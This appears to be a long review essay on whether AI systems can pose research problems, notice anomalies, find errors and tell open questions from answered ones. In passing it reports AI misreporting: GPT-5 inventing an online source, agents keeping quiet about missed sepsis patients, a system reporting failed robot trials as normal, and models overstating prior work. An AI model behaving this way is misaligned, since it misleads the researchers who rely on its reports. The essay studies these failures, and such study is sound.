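Some of the best evidence that AI can find problems in mathematics comes from systems that start with a broad goal and choose their own questions. *MECA* (2026) revises each conjecture together with an argument for why it might hold, using principles from the literature that have led to good hypotheses before. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) added experiments. Their agent calculates many examples and trains a small machine learning model to predict some property of them. The agent then examines what the model relied on, turns this into a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof.

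In one case the agent studied Kronecker coefficients, whole numbers that describe how certain symmetries combine. Each depends on three ways of splitting a number into parts, such as 7 = 4 + 2 + 1. The small model predicted which coefficients are zero, mostly from the largest part in each split. This led the agent to a condition that mathematicians already knew. The agent then tried a similar condition on the two largest parts, but counterexamples refuted it.

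Zeng and colleagues gave the agent five broad problems from Richard Stanley's well-known 2000 survey. One instruction was to look for criteria, formulas and constructions for a family of numbers called Schubert structure constants, and especially for when they are zero. This is close to "topic only", although Stanley had already identified the topics as important. Over 205 sessions, the agent produced new results on four of the five problems, often by changing the question or narrowing it to a special case it could handle. It also posed new open problems, in the form of a few conjectures that it left unproved.

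The strongest result is an inequality that the agent noticed in its calculations and then proved. It settles two conjectures that other mathematicians had published this year, so at least some people in the field wanted to know the answer. But people can suggest reading to the agent, and those conjectures may have guided it toward the inequality.

Another result needed human help at a key step. Schubert structure constants count geometric arrangements, and a quick test can sometimes show that a constant is zero by looking at only some of the dimensions involved. The agent found cases where the test needed five, six and then seven dimensions. It kept looking for the next example until the researchers told it to find a construction that works for every size. It found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough. Zeng and colleagues list this statement among the conjectures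 that the system generated, which somewhat overstates the system's role, since the researchers were the ones who recognized the general question.

The agent's special cases can also lose their value quickly. For one of Stanley's problems, the agent proved restrictions on where a counterexample to a famous conjecture could occur. OpenAI resolved the entire conjecture after Zeng and colleagues submitted their paper.

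OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are a far larger achievement than anything from these systems, but they are evidence about solving problems rather than posing them. The model produced results on about 9% of the problems people gave it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, among the problems with results, the model fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

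The model may have found some problems itself while solving others. Its proof that no procedure can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, depends on two other new results in the same release. If the model itself recognised that those two results were the ones to prove, that would count as problem finding. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders mostly can't tell what the model was given and what it came up with.

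The release also shows that people may not need to choose so carefully among existing problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. At that rate, a company can try every problem on a long list and see which ones the model solves, so the shortage is more likely to be of new problems worth adding.

AI companies may already be trying to show that their models can find good open problems. In October theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a prediction from an essay about OpenAI's internal model Bel. The prediction was that OpenAI would let Bel run on one problem in a mathematician's area and present its ability to find and exhaust all the related problems as a sign of research taste. No results accompany the prediction. If the demonstration happens, it will matter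 how the model chooses which related problems to pursue, because a model with research taste should be able to pick out the few worthwhile ones without working through them all.

### What mathematicians expect

Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, accepts that AI systems are "arguably" worse than mathematicians at asking questions and building theories. But he thinks reorganising the profession around those skills would be unwise, because universities change much more slowly than AI models. He also doubts that posing open problems was ever the point of mathematics, since a computer could eventually pose all of them by conjecturing every possible proposition in alphabetical order. Litt expects that people will still be needed even if a machine asks and answers fundamental questions, because human understanding doesn't follow automatically.

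Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to go on choosing the questions, and they put more weight on this skill. This is partly because they want mathematics to expand human knowledge, which a longer list of theorems doesn't do by itself. They accept that people's advantage may not last, so they differ from Litt mainly over what to plan for.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at DeepMind, suggests in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026) that the question may be hard to settle because there are two ways to understand mathematical progress. In what she calls the checklist model, mathematics progresses by resolving a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In her alternative, progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes, which people keep renegotiating. A machine that completed the list would have done most of the work of mathematics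 under the checklist model, but her alternative would still require somebody to decide what mathematics should do next, and a system trained on what mathematicians valued in the past might not be a good guide.

Researchers disagree less about what current systems can do. Gangloff holds that models don't yet explore mathematics without a fixed objective, as mathematicians do when they invent definitions and decide which results are worth stating. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) similarly finds that existing systems are optimised to construct mathematical objects rather than to select problems with taste. PatternMiner is a partial exception, because its agent changed its own questions and one of its answers settled a question mathematicians had asked. Two years earlier, language models were conjecturing that a certain set never has exactly nine elements.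 This fast progress supports Litt's warning against relying on the gap. But PatternMiner's agent still worked on topics that Stanley had chosen, and no system has yet posed a problem that large numbers of mathematicians have taken up, though some took up Graffiti's conjectures almost forty years ago.

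## Noticing anomalies

Outside mathematics, many research problems begin with an anomaly, a result that conflicts with what the observer expected. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that discovery begins when someone becomes aware of an anomaly, and that noticing one requires precise expectations. For example, a person has to know how a gas should behave to notice when one behaves strangely.

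One of Kuhn's examples is the discovery of X-rays. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a covered glass tube when a screen some distance away began to glow. He recognized the glow as an anomaly because he knew of nothing that could travel from the tube to the screen. He then had to rule out errors, such as a light leak. He saw that the glow mattered, and hardly left his laboratory for seven weeks. Finally, he told other scientists. At least one other investigator had already seen such a glow without discovering anything from it.

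An AI system could fail at any of these four steps: detecting a mismatch, ruling out error, seeing that the mismatch matters and reporting it. A system that flags everything wouldn't be much use either. Kuhn thought scientists were right to ignore most anomalies, since anyone who stopped to examine each one would get little else done.

### How scientists treat unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biology laboratories at work in the 1990s and found that more than half of their results were unexpected. The biologists usually first blamed their methods, for example a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature. They repeated or varied the experiment, and looked for a new explanation if the surprise persisted or similar ones followed. Colleagues at laboratory meetings often helped by challenging the first interpretation.

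*The Processes of Scientific Discovery* (1988) describes KEKADA, a program by Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon that pursued surprises in a similar way. It modelled the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea. In the early 1930s Krebs was adding various substances to slices of liver and measuring how much urea they produced. Ornithine and ammonia together produced far more than he expected. He focused on finding out why, and worked out that ornithine takes part in a cycle of reactions that turns ammonia into urea and regenerates the ornithine.

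Before each simulated experiment, KEKADA set a range for the expected result. If the result fell outside that range, the program made explaining the surprise its top priority. It then used general rules to propose next steps, such as testing whether similar substances have the same effect. Its research path was close to Krebs's. But Kulkarni and Simon had supplied the background chemistry and the results, and because those results came from sound experiments, the program could safely use surprises to choose what to study next.

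### Surprise as a number

Bayesian surprise measures how far a piece of evidence moves an observer's beliefs. If someone gives a claim probability *p* before seeing the evidence and *q* afterwards, the surprise in bits is

S = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Surprise can be measured as the divergence of the later belief from the earlier one. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a drug lowers fever, and a trial cuts that to 20%. The surprise is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1), or about 1.97 bits. A result that moves someone from 50% to 60% produces only about 0.03 bits.

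If the thermometers in the trial were broken, the doctor's belief could fall just as far and the score would still be 1.97 bits. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) points out that research agents face this problem because a single anomaly score can't distinguish a new mechanism from a corrupted measurement. Its remedy is to trust a change to an agent's principles only after the change survives independent tests on new cases.

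The doctor could also consider from the start that the thermometers might be broken. Suppose the trial has a 2% chance of showing no effect if the drug works and a 72% chance if it doesn't, so that seeing no effect lowers the doctor's belief that the drug works from 90% to 20%. If there is also a 10% chance that the thermometers are faulty, and faulty thermometers show no effect half the time whether or not the drug works, the same result lowers that belief only to 47%, and the surprise falls to 0.84 bits. The probability of a fault rises from 10% to 38%, which is a good reason to check the thermometers first, as Dunbar's biologists would have done.

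*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian surprise to search for discoveries in existing data. The system, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, receives a dataset but no question, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it. It prompts GPT-4o several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after providing the result, and converts the answers into beliefs. It then tests more hypotheses related to those that led to surprises, while still trying less explored directions.

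The system counts a result as a surprise only if it moves the average belief across 50%. This is a strict test, because the later belief pools the answers given before and after seeing the result. If GPT-4o says "true" nine times out of ten before the result and twice out of ten afterwards, the average belief falls from 0.83 to 0.55, which doesn't count as a surprise because it is still above 50%.

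AutoDiscovery measures surprise by how much a model's belief changes. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced science degrees agreed that the hypotheses were surprising in 67% of cases. When the search instead favoured hypotheses that GPT-4o rated as surprising, people agreed only 11% of the time. Measuring belief change therefore seems much better than asking a model to rate surprise.

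However, people rated AutoDiscovery's surprises no more interesting than the results of the other searches, with an average of 0.73 for AutoDiscovery and between 0.73 and 0.76 for the rest. The method helps detect mismatches, but somebody still has to judge which ones matter. The method could also count an error in a dataset as a discovery, or an established fact missing from GPT-4o's knowledge.

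The score's usefulness depends on how good the model's predictions are. Kanke's agents could forecast experimental results better than base rates alone, so a result that contradicts a current model's predictions can be informative. But a poorly calibrated model would often flag the wrong results as surprising.

### The gorilla in the data

Expectations can also hide anomalies. The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students invented data on the daily steps and body mass index of about 1,800 people. A plot of one against the other showed a picture of a gorilla. Some students had specific hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women take different numbers of steps, while others were just told to examine the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis. Students with a hypothesis often answered their questions without plotting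 the data.

The result is memorable, but it comes from only 33 students, with a p-value of 0.034. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* uses it to illustrate how weak the evidence is when a p-value falls just below 0.05. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the case for exploring data without hypotheses, although they agree that a bad hypothesis is a liability. Kuhn's account helps reconcile the two sides. The gorilla is an anomaly only to someone who expects steps and body mass to form a shapeless cloud of points, but a student busy calculating a correlation may never look at the plot.

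The February 2025 blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* reported giving the same data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-ended instruction. Both plotted the data, reported averages and missed the gorilla. When shown an image of the plot, GPT-4o mentioned an "artistic pattern" and Claude suggested the data might be artificial, but neither recognised the gorilla. The blogger had only one conversation with each model and never tried the version with hypotheses, so the post doesn't show whether a hypothesis makes models less observant. Both models are now very old.

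Plots help models in some cases. *Does visualization help AI understand data?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described datasets more accurately when they had a correct plot. But models may describe the usual pattern even when a plot shows the opposite. Couch and Altman (2025) found this in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* by altering famous datasets. In one, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. In another, they made larger diamonds appear to cost less. They tried 11 such changes on three leading models, three times each, according to Posit, the data science company that published the work. No model ever reported the altered diamond pattern, and all of them said that larger diamonds cost more.

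People also mistake anomalies for normal cases. Kuhn described a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. People confidently identified the impossible cards as normal. With longer exposures, most of them became confused and eventually saw the problem, though a few never did.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of a narrow task. Shin gave four models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, potentially life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung. When he asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the unrelated finding almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the unrelated finding in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models,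 Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in 53%.

The dangerous finding was easy to detect because it was written in the text, but the models mostly failed to mention it. They were partly following instructions, since they had been asked about the nodule, but a doctor who followed instructions so literally would be dangerous. In a smaller test of 24 cases, a separate model with an open-ended instruction to criticise the report restored every missing finding. A research team could similarly have one agent test the hypothesis and another look for anything odd.

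### Agents that notice and carry on

An agent can also notice an anomaly and then ignore it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. In some versions they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in others they reversed it so that the data supported a different one. One agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. It noticed that the gene it had in mind was missing from the data, but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

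With the original data, agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly, but they got 83% right without any data. When the evidence was missing, they said so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Distrusting data that contradict well-established biology can be reasonable, as Dunbar's scientists would agree. But in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so a reader wouldn't know there was anything to investigate. The agents could analyse the data, but their knowledge of biology apparently interfered. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

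The format of the questions also encouraged agents to ignore the missing evidence. Adding an option to say that the data were insufficient more than halved how often Claude Code agents gave the original answer after the evidence was removed. If developers train models on questions like these with verifiable rewards, a remembered answer gets the same reward as one worked out from the data, so the training does little to encourage models to look for surprises. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that agents with a single objective are likely to discard an anomalous result instead of using it to reconsider the objective.

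*Agon* (2026) describes much cruder failures by an automated research system. In a robotics experiment, the robot's controller never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completing normally and the system didn't notice. The system also accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as ordinary evidence. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often such systems catch problems.

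*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents ignore evidence. It analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records examined, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief because evidence contradicted it. However, the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the reasoning, including its own. The study had no human comparison. Dunbar's biologists didn't revise their theories at the first surprise either, though they usually responded to it in some way.

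### Finding errors in papers

Checking a paper for mistakes is narrower than noticing anomalies in general, because the reader already knows to look for errors. It is also easier to measure. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an acknowledged error.

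Later systems score much higher on mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and gives the harder ones more computing time, found 89.7%. The improvement since o3 is smaller than these figures suggest, because the study used a more lenient grader and left out errors such as duplicated images. o3 had already found about 63% of the equation and proof errors in the full collection when given four attempts.

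The tool was also useful before publication. Among 733 authors who answered a survey after trying it on papers for ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% said it found theoretical gaps that took more than an hour to fix. But only 65% considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer the survey.

False alarms matter because most papers probably don't contain a serious error. If 50 papers out of 1,000 do, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms waste somebody's time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve systems on papers with 357 planted errors, and most had false-alarm rates below 10% on copies without the planted errors. But *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*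 (2026) found that three open models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given, and one of the three, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost all of them.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 planted errors, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. A wrong number can conflict with another number in the same paper, but to notice a missing control group, a reader has to know there should be one.

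Even so, AI systems now find errors that experts have missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first, until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

This is very good evidence that Astra can calculate, but weaker evidence that it notices anomalies. It never saw the experts' solutions, and people spotted the mismatch by comparing the answers. A research group could still have a model repeat a calculation independently, then investigate any disagreement. Without web access, Astra also wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible, so its objections need checking too. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a related paper although the question specified different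 data, a mistake much like those of Zhang and Li's agents.

Formal proof exposes errors more systematically, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. An agent can't ignore a rejected step the way it can ignore a strange plot, but it still has to work out whether the fault lies in the published argument or in its own translation.

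AI systems can also check one another. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI verifier that reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and, in each, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Most of these successes are in mathematics and theoretical physics, where a reader can find an error by reasoning alone, while an experimenter who gets an odd measurement may have to go back to the laboratory.

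### Leaving the problem to someone else

Research is often teamwork, and agents in a team may assume a problem is someone else's responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

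With Claude Mythos Preview, software built by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by one agent working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Some told a teammate to deal with it. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or noticed it and didn't mention it.

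These behaviours seem to account for most of the gap. Averaged over five models, a single agent's software scored 24 points higher. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that matched on whether any agent tested the software, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points. This suggests that the behaviours caused the gap but doesn't prove it, since nobody randomly assigned agents to test or to keep quiet.

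The pattern was much weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. The same behaviours accounted for only about 16% of a smaller gap, and chance could explain even that. Teams discovered harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, so they had few occasions to raise it.

The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The remedy works when people can say in advance what kind of problem to look for. Missed sepsis cases were a known harm, but nobody had told Röntgen to watch for a glowing screen.

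## Recognising what is not known

Some research problems start with an anomaly, but many start when someone realises that nobody knows a particular thing. A question that nobody knows the answer to is easy to confuse with one that the model can't answer or one that leaves out a necessary fact.

A language model may not have the opening hours of a village museum, but the museum's staff can provide them. Nobody can say how long a train takes to travel 300 miles without knowing its speed. Unlike those two questions, whether the Goldbach conjecture is true needs research, because mathematicians don't have the answer and adding detail to the question wouldn't help.

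A model's difficulty with a question is poor evidence that the field lacks an answer. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, gave GPT-5 a problem about error-correcting codes that is equivalent to this puzzle: given *n* people, how few lists of pairs are enough to ensure that, for any group of two or more people, at least one list contains an odd number of the pairs within that group?

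A simple argument shows that *n* lists are enough. GPT-5 insisted that this was roughly the minimum, gave several faulty proofs, and invented an online discussion in which one of the two experts had supposedly received that answer. When the experts challenged it, it correctly proved that at least *n*/2 lists, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a way to use exactly that many, so ten people need only five lists. The question had puzzled both GPT-5 and the experts, but it wasn't open. Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 gave.

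Conversely, a model can answer a question that the field could not, as GPT-6 Astra did when it proved that the error in Pauling's estimate approaches zero. We therefore need to test whether a model can answer a question separately from whether the field can.

### When the model can't answer

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. On the Brier score, which Kanke used for agents' forecasts, an answer given with 90% confidence costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. If a model always states confidence *p* and is right a share *q* of the time, its average cost is

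(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A model that always reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. Always reporting 60% would make it perfectly calibrated and remove the 0.09, but its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. To reduce the remaining 0.24 without getting better at the task, it would have to report higher confidence for the answers that are more likely to be right.

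Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration worse. The team also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over from trivia to arithmetic and code, but the models' confidence levels were often wrong on the new tasks. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested 20 models and found them well behind people at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

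Kadavath and colleagues saw that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it could answer the question. They compared two similarly capable models trained on different data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This suggests some self-knowledge. But even a perfect estimate of general difficulty wouldn't establish that a question is open, since many very hard questions have published answers.

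In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

Overconfidence reduced the models' earnings when they could choose which jobs to accept. In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and, for each job it accepted, earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. It could do about half of the jobs, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models' choices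 were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the poor decisions came mainly from those estimates.

Experience within a single task didn't reliably help either. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This is worrying for research, where a project can take months and someone has to decide whether to continue.

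Some newer models may have the opposite problem, like the agents that gave up within minutes in the OpenFrontiers test. When Yao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5.5 to continue, most of its attempts stalled while it repeated that no progress was possible, but it solved four problems after previously solving none. It may have stopped early out of a habit of saving effort or because it misjudged its chances. Either way, "I can't solve this" was a poor guide even to the model's own abilities.

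### When the question is incomplete

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to give a definite answer when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even with more detail. Others lack a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. The rest include questions with false premises and questions about events after the model's training.

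The 20 models did well on questions that nobody can answer, with near-perfect results on one dataset, but struggled with the other categories. That doesn't mean they could recognise an open research problem. It is obvious that nobody knows what Julius Caesar dreamt the night before he died, but an open question in chemistry can look just like one that a paper answered decades ago.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer questions that can't be answered. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. In a separate series of models released at successive stages of training, the stage that used verifiable rewards also reduced how often the model declined. That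 makes sense, because rewarding correct answers doesn't reward a model for pointing out that a question has none.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Telling models when to abstain helped considerably. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it.

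After recognising that a question is incomplete, a system still has to work out what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. From a list of possible questions, it should choose the one about how many eggs she had at the start, since it already knows how many she ate.

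Leading models of the time correctly chose what was missing from a problem more than 80% of the time in school mathematics, but less than half the time in logic and planning. They often failed even when they could solve the complete problem, so solving a problem and identifying what is missing from it are partly separate skills. The comparison between subjects is less fair, because the mathematics problems offered three or four choices on average, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning.

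QuestBench is still much easier than research, because the right question is always on the list and somebody already has the answer. A biologist whose experiment depends on an unmeasured quantity has to think of that quantity without a list, then check whether anyone has measured it.

### The Erdős problems that weren't open

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he said that "open" on his site meant only that he hadn't seen a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

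In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe giving GPT-5 every problem marked as open on the list and asking it to search for a solution or significant progress. One solution it found was in a paper that covered a more general class of functions and never mentioned Erdős or his problem. Another was a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in a second paper, in German. An ordinary keyword search would probably have missed both. Olson's (2025) claim in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet therefore understates what it did.

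Human searches had missed these solutions for decades, so a model that finds them is useful for checking whether problems are open. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on a problem that someone had already solved in a paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Bloom, Tao and others have since posted failed AI searches on the site, as what Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no solution is in the literature. To see how much such a certificate is worth, suppose that 5% of problems listed as open have a published solution, and that a search finds 70% of those solutions. After one failed search, the chance of a hidden solution falls from 5% to

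0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) ≈ 1.6%

A second search by the same model would probably miss the same obscure papers, so a search by an expert who knows the older terminology might help more.

Existing solutions to supposedly open problems kept turning up. Jiang and colleagues describe a later AI effort on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, which dealt with 13 of them, including eight that already had solutions in the literature. In January 2026, AI systems also proved several Erdős problems. One of these had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and few researchers would think to look there.

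For another problem, number 728, a volunteer searched for earlier solutions and found none. The same volunteer had often found them for other problems that AI had supposedly solved first. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore treats the AI proof as the first solution, while accepting that nobody can rule out an earlier one.

A problem can also be open only because hardly anyone has tried it. *OEIS Open* (2026) collects conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry lists no links or references. A search that finds no solution is weaker evidence that these conjectures are hard than it would be for one that people have worked on for 50 years.

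### Finding an answer and producing one

OpenFrontiers has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Yao and colleagues label a problem open if its source claims that it is, and record the date of the claim, but they don't check each problem themselves. The 46% of records they left unassessed come mostly from sources that don't state whether the problems are still open, such as a workshop that listed its open problems in 2008 and never updated the list. More than 60% of the unassessed records come from one collection of workshop lists. Leaving them unassessed was sensible, since the alternative was to call them open without evidence.

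They were more careful about the 200 problems they used to test AI systems. They looked for earlier solutions to the recently solved problems, and a second reviewer tried to find reasons to reject each new one. Even so, when they rechecked an earlier version of 90 problems, they removed one whose answer was already in the literature. They also reclassified four "open" problems because someone had solved them in 2026, so even a correct label can become outdated within months.

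The agents that Yao and colleagues tested solved at most seven of 40 recently solved problems without access to the literature. Further tests with access show that finding an answer is very different from producing one. Access to material that predated the solutions didn't reliably help. With the live web, the best agent solved 27 problems. Of the 181 successes across all runs with web access, 167 came after the agent had opened a page containing a known solution. The agents failed to solve one Erdős problem in 28 attempts without the live web, but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with it.

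Yao and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the web results mostly measure retrieval. But retrieval is the skill that matters for finding a gap in a field. The best agent also had to submit a complete computer-checked proof, so its 13 failures don't mean it missed 13 published solutions. An agent that found the right paper and correctly concluded that the problem wasn't open could still have received no credit, whereas a test of gap finding would score that conclusion.

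### Reading gaps out of papers

Models can also search papers for knowledge gaps. *GAPMAP* (2025) reports that models are highly accurate at extracting these gaps from biomedical papers, including ones that the text only implies. This could save researchers a lot of reading. But a sentence such as "it remains unclear whether the drug works in children" is evidence of what its authors didn't know when they wrote it, and someone may have tested the drug in children since then.

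Instructions can also make a model report gaps that do not exist. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) used a prompt that required the model to list at least one gap and exactly five research questions, even when it was given only one paper. The prompt did not allow the answer that the paper left nothing worth asking.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested more directly whether models recognise that nobody has studied a question. Zyskind took 40 questions from papers that a machine learning conference had just accepted, all published after the models' training. The models could search earlier papers but not the one that answered the question. In some sessions, a researcher asked whether anyone had studied the question and the model answered normally. In others, the model had to choose yes or no.

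GPT-6 Astra correctly chose "no" for 98% of the questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Its ordinary answers usually acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. The other five models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Across a wider set of 22 models, more capable models judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

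These answers exaggerated how close published work came to answering the questions, though some hedging is good advice because an open question may be only a trivial step beyond a published one. In 43 cases, three of the models described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important respect. A separate check by Astra found 34 of those descriptions wrong, and the models themselves rejected 31 of the 34 when asked to check the papers. Building Astra's answers from its own yes-or-no judgements and its checks of the papers raised its share of clear answers to 95%. The failure therefore seems to be mostly in reporting, which should be easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

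The 98% is weak evidence because every question in that set was open, so a model that called every question open would have scored 100%. A better test used 40 questions that published papers had already answered. Astra recognised all of them as answered when the answering paper was on its reading list, but only 68% when it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 98% to 55%. If a search misses the crucial paper, these models may call about a third or more of answered questions open. They probably recognised many of the others from memory, which wouldn't work for a paper published last month.

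### Can models judge novelty?

Many systems that generate research ideas use a model to judge which ideas are new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges on pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised as original. The other came from either a rejected paper whose originality they had disputed or an older language model simply asked for a novel idea.

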